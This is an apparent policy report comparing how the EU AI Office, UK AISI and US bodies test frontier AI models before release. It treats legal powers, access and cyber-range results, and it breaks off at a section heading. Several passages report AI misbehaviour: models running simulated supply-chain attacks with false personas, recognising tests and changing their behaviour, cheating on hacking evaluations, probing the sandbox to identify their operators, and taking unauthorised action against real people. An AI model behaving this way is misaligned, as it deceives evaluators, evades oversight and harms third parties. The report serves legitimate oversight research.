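# Dividing AI Model Testing Between National Institutes and Supranational Regulators

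## What pre-release testing is and who carries it out

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model's capabilities, risks and safeguards before its developer releases it. Developers run these tests themselves and often invite outside specialists to run more. Since 2023, governments have also tested models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine models by agreement with the companies that build them. As testing institutes, they cannot themselves order a developer to do anything, whereas a regulator can legally demand information or access, order changes or impose fines. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has held such powers since August 2026. It is supranational, meaning that its legal authority sits above the level of states. These bodies are interested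 in the same small set of models, and no common rules divide the work among them.

The term "general-purpose AI model" comes from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Act's definition, set out in the annotated text of *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. The model behind a chatbot that also writes software and answers questions about virology meets this definition, but a program that only finds tumours in scans does not. The most capable general-purpose models are legally classed as models with systemic risk, and their developers have extra duties.

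A general-purpose model is awkward to test because it has no single intended use to check it against, whereas a crash test can assume that people will drive the car. Testers therefore pick particular dangers and look for each one. They also have to choose which models to test. In its first year, UK AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art. It argued that state-backed evaluators can bring national security expertise that others lack.

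### What the tests look for

Some tests measure capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes them in *Frontier Capability Assessments* as procedures for finding out whether a model has abilities that could increase risks to public safety, such as helping with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks. They can be as simple as an exam. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's latest flagship model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions drawn from laboratory work. The expert baseline was 21.6%. Other capability tests have the model act as an agent, planning and carrying out a task over many steps. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models broke into a simulated company network, although the testers had planted no deliberate way in.

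UK AISI ran that test with the models' cyber safeguards off, and SecureBio left refused questions out of its exam scores. Both choices follow from the aim of measuring capability, because a refusal gives no evidence of what a model could do if somebody got past it.

Testers also attack a model's safeguards to find out whether someone could get past them. A released model usually has two layers of safeguards. The model itself is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. SecureBio tested these layers by asking GPT-6.2 Astra for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their orders. With the classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused them all. With the full production safeguards on, every variant refused every request.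 SecureBio thought the model's weak tendency to refuse still mattered, because an attacker might trick the classifiers or OpenAI might switch them off for trusted customers.

A third group of tests concerns the model's own conduct: whether it deceives users, breaks restrictions or takes harmful actions in pursuit of a task. Constantin (2026) reported one such result in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. During these exercises the model made up false personas and slipped harmful code into mock open-source projects that other software would have relied on. The model touched no real systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its testing, covers all three kinds of test and includes outside conduct tests by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, a private evaluator.

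Conduct results need the most careful reading. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. A clean result may therefore only mean that the model recognised the test, though a bad result is still informative.

### One model from training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. The public record of the model's last weeks before release is fairly full, and following those weeks is the easiest way to see the points at which an outsider could test such a model.

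*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes that, before training starts, companies state which internal and external teams will evaluate the model and what support those teams will have. Anyone could then check at release whether the company kept to its plan.

During training, the developer saves successive versions of the model, called checkpoints, and an outsider with access could test any of them. Developers already plan their own tests for this stage. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies, which set capability thresholds and provide for evaluations during training and before and after release.

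The term "pre-release" tends to obscure the period when a company is already using a new model internally. This period lasts weeks or months, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. OpenAI also deployed GPT-6.2 Astra internally before release, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on that deployment. The evaluator METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that at this stage staff could misuse a model, the model could act against its developer's intentions, and thieves could steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. METR wanted earlier evaluations for dangerous capabilities. UK AISI has since moved in the same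 direction, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as now emerging during development.

SecureBio gained access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, 22 days before release. It delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions of the model, close to the planned public one, on 6 November. It sent OpenAI its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. OpenAI had time to repair a safeguard, and did so, but it probably could not have retrained the model in that time if the problem had been in the model itself.

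Testing can continue after release, when anyone with an account can probe the public version. Ordinary users cannot get the version with its safeguards off, so capability tests still depend on the developer's cooperation or on legal power to require access. UK AISI's hacking test results for GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 1 December, two weeks after the model's release.

### Four functions, often in different hands

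Testing a model involves four tasks: setting the standard, getting access, running the test and acting on the result. In the biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, three organisations, none of them a public body, shared this work. The AI Evaluator Forum set the standard that SecureBio aimed to follow, AEF-1, which covers the transparency of independent assessments. OpenAI granted access, and SecureBio chose the methods and ran the tests. SecureBio's role gave it no power to require changes, but OpenAI acted on the finding about refusals by supplying an updated variant, which refused every screening-evasion request even with the classifiers off.

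Public bodies can hold the same functions in other combinations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which brings together institutes from nine countries and the EU, works on standards. It completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026, but the guidance does not give the Network's members access to models. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the advice, much of which is about making results comparable. Two testers can get different scores from the same model if they run it with different settings or mark its answers by different criteria, so an institute that hopes to use another's results needs to know which settings and criteria were used.

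Access may even depend on a government that has no part in the test, whatever the tester's skill. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the Trump administration asked American developers not to give UK AISI new models before release, then reversed that request in October.

EU law allows a different split. Under the European Commission's *Article 92* text, the Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it on its behalf. The experts would do the technical work, and the Commission would decide what to do with the findings. A body can therefore have strong legal powers without employing the best testers, provided it can find good ones and judge what they report.

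### The four authorities compared

The EU AI Office is the only main authority in the EU, the UK or the US that can both compel access and stop a release. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out its powers, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) adds detail on access and urgent measures. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes UK AISI as relying on the goodwill of developers.

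By October 2026, CAISI, the US AI testing agency, had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The federal framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House withheld the text, metrics and start date when it announced the framework in August.

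Among the states, California has set the pattern with its law SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks.

| Authority | Legal basis | Power to compel access to a model | Power to stop a release |
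|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | AI Act, Articles 91–93 and 101 | Yes, including source code and weights | Yes, for non-compliance or serious systemic risk; in urgent cases by interim measure |
| UK AISI | No statute of its own; a directorate of a government department | No | No |
| CAISI (US) | Agreements with developers | No | No |
| US state authorities | State laws, such as California's SB 53 | Not under SB 53, which requires disclosure | Not under SB 53 |

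The table shows legal powers, and ranking the bodies by experience would nearly reverse the order. UK AISI has three years of testing experience. The AI Office has had its powers for only a few months, and Christoph described the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller.

### What can go wrong when authorities overlap

Duplication is the repetition of a test that adds little to earlier results. Two bodies can test the same model without duplicating each other's work. SecureBio and UK AISI both examined GPT-6.2 Astra, but SecureBio looked at biology and UK AISI looked at hacking. Repeating the same test can also be useful. SecureBio put the same screening-evasion requests to two variants of the model, both with the classifiers off, and the refusal rate rose from 2.1% to 100% because OpenAI had changed the model in between.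 INESIA, the French evaluation institute, advises testers with limited resources to establish first what decision a result would inform and which results would change the next step. This is a reasonable way to tell a useful repeat from a wasteful one.

Forum shopping means choosing the authority or place one expects to be most lenient or fastest. A developer might show a model early to an institute that can only advise, and release it first in countries where no regulator can demand more. Forum shopping is hard to prove from the outside because a developer may choose a quick or convenient tester without wanting to escape scrutiny.

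A coverage gap is a model, risk or stage of development that no authority tests. A gap can arise because a regulator with full legal power never runs a test, or because a skilled institute cannot get access to the model. Developers' internal use of a model before release is an obvious candidate, since an outside tester may first see the model only weeks before its release.

Some overlap between testers protects against gaps. Rost lists redundancy, institutional diversity and resistance to single points of failure among the features that keep an oversight system working under stress. In model testing, one institute may lose its access or overlook a weakness, and a model may recognise one tester's methods but not another's. Rost also illustrates the drawbacks of redundancy with the various tools American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Each jurisdiction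 chooses its own tools, so no single faulty one can compromise sentencing nationally, but no body monitors them across states and the jurisdictions do not share performance data. The comparison is limited because these tools are far simpler than a general-purpose model and the assessment is one analyst's judgement, but it suggests that testers who never exchange results can duplicate much of each other's work and still miss problems.

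Authorities can use each other's results in two main ways. Under mutual recognition, a binding agreement requires them to accept specified results of each other's work. Under reliance, an authority uses another's assessment but still makes its own decision.

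## How the EU divides model oversight between Brussels and the member states

EU law treats AI models separately from the products companies build on them and gives them separate supervisors. Article 88 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so no French authority can fine the Paris developer Mistral for breaking them. The Commission must entrust enforcement to its AI Office.

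The Act calls products such as chatbots and programs that rank job applicants "AI systems". National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on the market, supervise most of these systems. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can examine a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. The provider is the company that develops a model or system and markets it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work, such as an employer with a hiring tool, is a deployer.

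In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) described the arrangement as a hybrid and noted researchers' view that its national side remains dominant, with a risk of uneven enforcement. That is a fair description of the Act as a whole, but EU-level bodies are responsible for almost all testing of general-purpose models.

### The products that moved to Brussels

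In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that put more AI systems under central supervision. The original Article 75 already gave the AI Office powers over systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The new version, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75 AI Act* reproduces, makes the AI Office the only supervisor of these systems and also covers models and systems made by different companies in the same corporate group. The AI Office also supervises AI systems within the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU supervises under its Digital Services Act, whoever made the model.

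The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, justifies the change by the need for coherence and the reach of the systems concerned. There is also a practical argument, since an authority investigating a chatbot would soon have questions about the model behind it, and two authorities could end up asking the same company the same questions.

National authorities still oversee some systems even when one company made both the model and the product. These include AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, and AI that helps run critical infrastructure. National authorities also oversee systems for the administration of justice and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The Omnibus justifies this on the grounds that many of these fields already have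 specialist supervisors. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI systems that the EU's own institutions use.

The AI Office's exclusive role covers providers, and it covers deployers only when they belong to the same company or group as the provider. A bank that uses another company's chatbot to answer its customers therefore remains under national supervision for that use.

Stronger investigative powers came with the new products. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* text, AI Office officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, the national authority must help the officials, with the police if necessary. In countries that require a court's permission for an inspection, the judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not decide whether the inspection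 is necessary.

Articles 91 to 93, which govern the supervision of models, contain no such right of entry. A developer that also sells its own chatbot can be inspected as the chatbot's provider, and the AI Office could probably use what it found to supervise the model, since the law requires only that the information be used for purposes of the AI Act. But the right covers only premises in the EU, and the American developers do most of their work elsewhere.

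### One model in two products

If an American company releases a general-purpose model in the EU and sells a chatbot that runs on it, the AI Office supervises both. The Office also deals with the matter if the chatbot fails to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists this disclosure among the duties that took effect in August 2026.

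An Italian firm now licenses the same model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants. The AI Office still supervises the model, but the Italian market surveillance authority supervises the tool and the employers in Italy that use it. The Act classes hiring as a high-risk use, which brings extra duties for the tool's provider. The Omnibus postponed those duties until 2 December 2027, so for the next year the Italian authority can enforce little against the tool beyond the Act's general prohibitions and transparency rules.

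If the American company bought the Italian firm, supervision of the tool's provider would pass from Italy to Brussels, even though the software and its risks would be the same. Brussels would also supervise the provider if the American company had written the hiring tool itself, because hiring is not among the exceptions.

Suppose next that, once the high-risk rules apply, the Italian authority finds that the tool marks down older applicants. It can examine the tool's code and the data the Italian firm used. But the cause may lie in the model, and the authority has to go through Brussels to investigate that.

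### How national authorities can call on the Commission

Articles 75 and 88 provide four routes.

| Situation of the national authority | What it can ask for | Deadline for the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model | The relevant information, which the AI Office obtains from the developer | 30 days |
| It suspects a breach involving a system that the AI Office supervises | An assessment and, if necessary, enforcement | Four months to say whether it will act |
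| It needs action on a general-purpose model to do its own job | Use of the Commission's powers over models | None |
| It suspects a breach by a general-purpose system that deployers can use directly for a high-risk purpose | A joint evaluation with the AI Office | None |

The 30-day route fits the hiring tool best. The Italian authority must first make all appropriate efforts to get the information itself. The AI Office then decides which information is relevant and passes it on, so the authority receives documents or answers but no access to the model. If the authority wanted somebody to test the model for age bias, it would have to use the third route and persuade the Commission, which could refuse, that a test was necessary and proportionate.

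The four-month route places firmer duties on the AI Office, which must take "utmost account" of the request, give reasons if it declines to act, and report on progress if it goes ahead. But the request has to pass through the country's single point of contact, and many countries missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to name one. Marcelin reported that by March 2026 the European Commission's list had eight entries for 27 member states. The Commission still listed eight in April, and three of those awaited a final national decision. France and Germany had no entry.

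The Italian firm could also complain to the European Commission, which runs a channel for businesses that build on another company's model, if, for instance, the developer had skipped its evaluations or withheld technical information. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the Act, considers such firms well placed to complain because they receive the model's technical documentation and know how it behaves in use. A rejected applicant could complain to the national authority about the tool, but it is unsettled whether that right extends to suspected breaches by the model's developer.

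### From notification to fine

The AI Office can learn of a model before its developer has finished training it. Under *Art. 52 AI Act*, as published by ai-act-law.eu, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the condition if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, as *Recital 112*, published by Mishcon de Reya, points out, so they can usually tell ahead of time that a model will cross the threshold. The provider may argue that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk. If the provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative.

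Under EU law, the provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, the provider must do this before the model first goes on the market and may use its own staff or independent outsiders. Notification does not start a waiting period, and the provider does not need an official to approve the test results before release.

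After notification, the AI Office usually holds talks with the provider. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these talks "technical compliance dialogues" and describes them as the office's first tool of choice. They need no legal trigger, and the office held them throughout the year before it gained its formal powers, with mixed results. In March, an official quoted by Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* said that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including a summary of training data that the Act requires. Since August, the office has been able to make a formal demand when talks are unhelpful.

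Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can request the documentation that a model's provider has to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. It must say why it wants the information and set a deadline. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its own work.

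Article 92 governs evaluations of the model itself and requires the AI Office to consult the European AI Board first. Each member state has one representative on the Board, so national governments have a voice but no veto. The European Commission text allows an evaluation on two grounds. The first is that the information from an Article 91 request was insufficient to assess compliance, so in an ordinary compliance case the AI Office must request information before it tests the model. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a warning from the Scientific Panel, and in that case the AI Office can test the model without requesting information first.

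The Commission can then request measures where they are "necessary and appropriate". According to the European Commission's *Article 93* text, it can tell a provider to comply with its obligations, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require the provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. If a provider offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, then reopen it if the provider breaks them.

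As a last step, the European Commission can fine a provider. *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The same cap applies whether a provider breaks the Act's substantive rules, ignores an information request, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a measure. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

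None of these steps requires a provider to get approval before release. A company can notify the AI Office of a model, test it and launch it while the Office is still reading the documents. The formal procedure is also slow compared with a model launch. A provider has at least 21 days just to answer preliminary findings, while SecureBio's whole involvement with GPT-6.2 Astra before release lasted 22 days. Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models that went on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

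The European Commission's closest equivalent to a veto is the interim measure, which can keep a model off the market. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, lets the Commission impose one before it opens formal proceedings. This requires an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It also requires a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning evidence that looks sufficient before a full investigation. An alarming test result might not be enough on its own, because the Commission would have to connect it to a breach, perhaps by arguing that the provider had failed in its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

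The Commission would also need the evidence in time. Its best chance would be an early notification followed by a frank dialogue, and the company would largely determine how frank that dialogue is.

### What an official test could look like

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The regulation has more detailed rules on access than the AI Act, which mentions only programming interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools".

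The European Commission can now specify access to a model's weights, the computers that host it, and its internal state while it runs, which evaluators may modify as well as inspect. It can ask for everything the provider's own employees can use. Its decision may set a minimum connection speed, since a slow connection makes long tests impractical. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a check on how a model answers simple questions would hardly justify a demand for the weights.

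Providers must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the test. These constraints probably include safeguards, which UK AISI can have switched off only if the developer agrees.

The regulation also lets the Commission require a provider to switch off logging that could track the Commission's access to a model, but only as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Companies normally log what users send to their models, and a company that logged an official evaluation could learn the questions and train its next model to answer them well.

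If the Commission wants outside experts to run the test, it can pick them from a standing list, hire them through public procurement or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. Before appointing an expert it has to consider:

- ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider
- contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months
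- earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission
- the expert's arrangements for keeping information secure

The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if it finds serious doubts about the expert's independence.

The condition on contracts could count against the best-qualified candidates. Evaluators have mostly gained their experience of the most capable models by working with the companies that make them, so these candidates are likely to have recent agreements to declare. Under the regulation, the Commission must take such ties into account, but they do not automatically disqualify a candidate. If the Commission applied the condition strictly, it would shrink a pool of evaluators that Christoph already considered small.

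### Outside evaluation under the Code of Practice

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta has not. Following the Code does not prove compliance. According to the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the AI Office will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code and will give them "increased trust". Companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information.

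The Act lets a provider do all its own evaluations, but signatories to the Code's safety and security chapter also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model. A signatory can go without outside evaluators only if the new model is no riskier than a suitable earlier one, or if the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

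A test by a public institute can probably satisfy this commitment. The Code's criteria for evaluators concern expertise, independence, information security and respect for confidentiality, and a government body can meet them as well as a private one can. A developer that gave UK AISI proper access before release could reasonably present the institute's findings as outside evaluation, but only for the risks they covered, so a hacking test would not meet the biology requirement.

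The institute's result would have no special status under the Act and would not bind the AI Office, but it could affect what the Office does next. In a compliance case, the Commission may evaluate a model only if the information it already has is insufficient. A thorough report from a respected institute would make it harder to argue that the information is insufficient, while a thin report, or one that revealed a problem, would make it easier.

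### Who would do the work

The AI Office has too few staff to make full use of its legal powers. Christoph cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Since then, the Omnibus has added chatbots, platform AI and some pre-market checks to the office's duties. In the law's preamble, the European Parliament and Council wrote that the Commission should give the office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but they left the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

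The office has ways to extend its capacity. It has put technical assistance on AI safety out to tender, and the European Commission says one part of the contract covers the evaluation of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. For the AI systems it supervises, the office can charge the company responsible for a breach the full cost of the investigation. Private or public certification bodies carry out the pre-market checks, which at present mainly concern biometric systems, and the provider pays them directly. Articles 91 to 93 provide no similar way to charge a developer for evaluating a general-purpose model.

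Part of the expertise should come from the Scientific Panel. The Commission chooses its members for their knowledge of AI, and they can advise national authorities as well as the AI Office. The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. If at least a simple majority of members support an alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, as the Future of Life Institute explains. The Office has four months to answer a national authority about a suspect AI system, so a national institute that found something dangerous in a model might do best to take its evidence to the panel.

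France and Germany both have public bodies that could supply such evidence. INESIA, which the French government set up in 2025, draws on existing organisations such as the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is a cybersecurity authority that also works on AI security. The AI Act gives neither body power over general-purpose models. They can advise their own governments, whose representatives the AI Office must consult before an evaluation. They can also help national authorities investigate products such as the hiring tool.

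They could also test models for the Commission if they passed the independence and security checks. A public institute has no owner in the AI industry, which is an advantage over many private evaluators. But if it had a testing agreement with a developer, the Commission would have to weigh that agreement like any other recent contract. The AI Act does not require the Commission to use either body, and it reserves no part of model testing for them.

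## National institutes that test by agreement with developers

The UK AI Security Institute has no more legal power over AI models than INESIA or the BSI, yet OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all work with it. The British government set it up in 2023, and it began testing unreleased models that winter. The institute's stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

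### From agreement to published result

The AI Security Institute's tests depend on partnerships with developers, which its *Updates on AISI's work* lists by date. The institute expanded its research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026 it formed a partnership with Microsoft that covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards. It describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. These partnerships do not entitle the institute to any particular model. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release".

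The developer therefore controls which version the institute sees and for how long. OpenAI let it test a pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November. In 2025 the institute tested the conduct of an unreleased snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Beyond testing individual models, one of its teams has been given access to attack the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own AI systems for misbehaviour.

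The institute needs no agreement to test models with downloadable weights. In July 2026 it reported that two such Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. But it usually has to wait until the weights are public, and by then the developer can no longer recall the model.

The institute designs many of its own tests, and it has found several ways the scores can mislead. In July it reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so someone has to check how a model solved the tasks as well as count them. It also found that agents' scores change when they can use more computing power, so a tight limit can make a model look less capable than it is. In April an agent confined to an isolated test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator.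 A model that can do this may also be able to tell that it is being tested.

Computer Weekly reported that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, has defended this way of working because the institute can help developers find and fix weaknesses before a model is widely used. For that to work, the developer has to hear about a weakness before the public does.

The institute publishes its findings later and selectively. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, but the headlines and summaries on its blog had named only five. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a detailed account of a dangerous ability could help someone reproduce it. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members of the Network want evaluators to explain their methods well enough for others to repeat a test. The members have not agreed on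 what evaluators should withhold.

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a parliamentary committee called in 2024 for the institute to name the models it had tested before release, summarise the results and state whether it had requested changes. The last disclosure would be the most useful, because without it outsiders can hardly tell whether a test made a model safer.

If the institute finds a serious problem, it can tell the developer, warn the rest of government or publish. It cannot delay the release, but its warnings can still have effects elsewhere. On 29 November it warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham quoted the letter to MPs the next day, in a session that Byrne (2026) transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

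### The December hacking tests

The institute measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that represents a small and weakly defended company. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks. On the hardest set of separate hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. In under 11 minutes, GPT-5.5 solved one exercise that the institute estimated could take a human expert about 12 hours.

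Zero Energy, the range behind the December results, was meant to be much harder than earlier ranges. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a weak path planted for models to find, but Zero Energy had none and followed many of the practices security specialists recommend.

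| Model | Completed runs in which it solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models worked without human help and built or repaired some of their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its ranges.

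The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its release. Twelve runs of that length would not have fitted into four days if run one at a time, so several must have run at once. OpenAI had unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, so the Zero Energy result for that model appeared almost three months after the announcement. OpenAI's system card had already included the institute's conduct tests of GPT-6 Astra.

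Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off safeguards that a member of the public would face. The result is good evidence that the model can get through a hardened network on its own, but much weaker evidence about how an attack on an alert company would go.

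A stronger model cannot beat a score of 12 out of 12, so the Zero Energy range can now separate the best models only by time and cost. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute will need harder ranges, and each may be useful for only months.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, and the test gave the government independent confirmation of that rating. It also gave the NCSC grounds to tell organisations to reassess their defences. This may have been the test's most useful effect, since OpenAI launched the model four days after the testing ended.

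### What consent makes possible

A company has less to fear from a tester that cannot fine it. According to an EU official, larger developers were hesitant in dealing with the AI Office even before it gained its enforcement powers. UK AISI, by contrast, has tested models with their safeguards off and attacked companies' internal monitors. The comparison is imperfect because the two bodies wanted different things, but it fits the view that developers are more open with an adviser than with a future enforcer.

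Voluntary tests can also start quickly. UK AISI needs only the developer's agreement, while the European Commission must complete formal steps before it evaluates a model.

The institute's other strengths are its specialist staff and its links with security agencies. In Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, puts the institute's funding at £80 million a year. That is a large budget for a public tester, though Metreweli contrasts it with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, which is more than 25,000 times as much.

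Expertise has not prevented serious mistakes. In July the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. The institute later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a software supply-chain attack. By October it had tightened the security of its tests but said work remained. Any tester of dangerous capabilities risks such accidents, but one that depends on developers' goodwill could also lose access to their models afterwards.

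Of these advantages, only trust and speed clearly depend on the lack of legal power. A regulator could hire the same specialists and work with the same agencies if the government paid for them.

### When access is refused

The main objection to voluntary testing is that a developer can stop cooperating. This worry dates almost from the institute's first tests. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to give the institute access to models before release. Computer Weekly reported that by the following year, MPs were concerned about Politico reports that the institute had been unable to get access to some of them.

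Another government can also interfere, as the Trump administration did when it asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI, a request it reversed in October. A British law could have given the companies a legal reason to cooperate, but it might not have settled the dispute, because they would still have had to choose between two governments.

A developer can also reduce its cooperation without ending it, for example by offering a shorter test or an older version, or by objecting to publishing a result. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham in November that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI for safety. Companies have secrets to protect, but readers cannot judge whether a redaction is justified without knowing what was removed.

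Rost uses a definition of accountability in which an overseer must be able to see what a company does, require it to justify its conduct and impose consequences if the answer is unsatisfactory. Voluntary testing can provide the first while the company cooperates. Parliament has provided some of the second. In October, Byrne's committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their work with the institute, according to its notice *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Neither the institute nor the committee can impose consequences on a developer that releases a model against the institute's advice.

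### The argument over a British law

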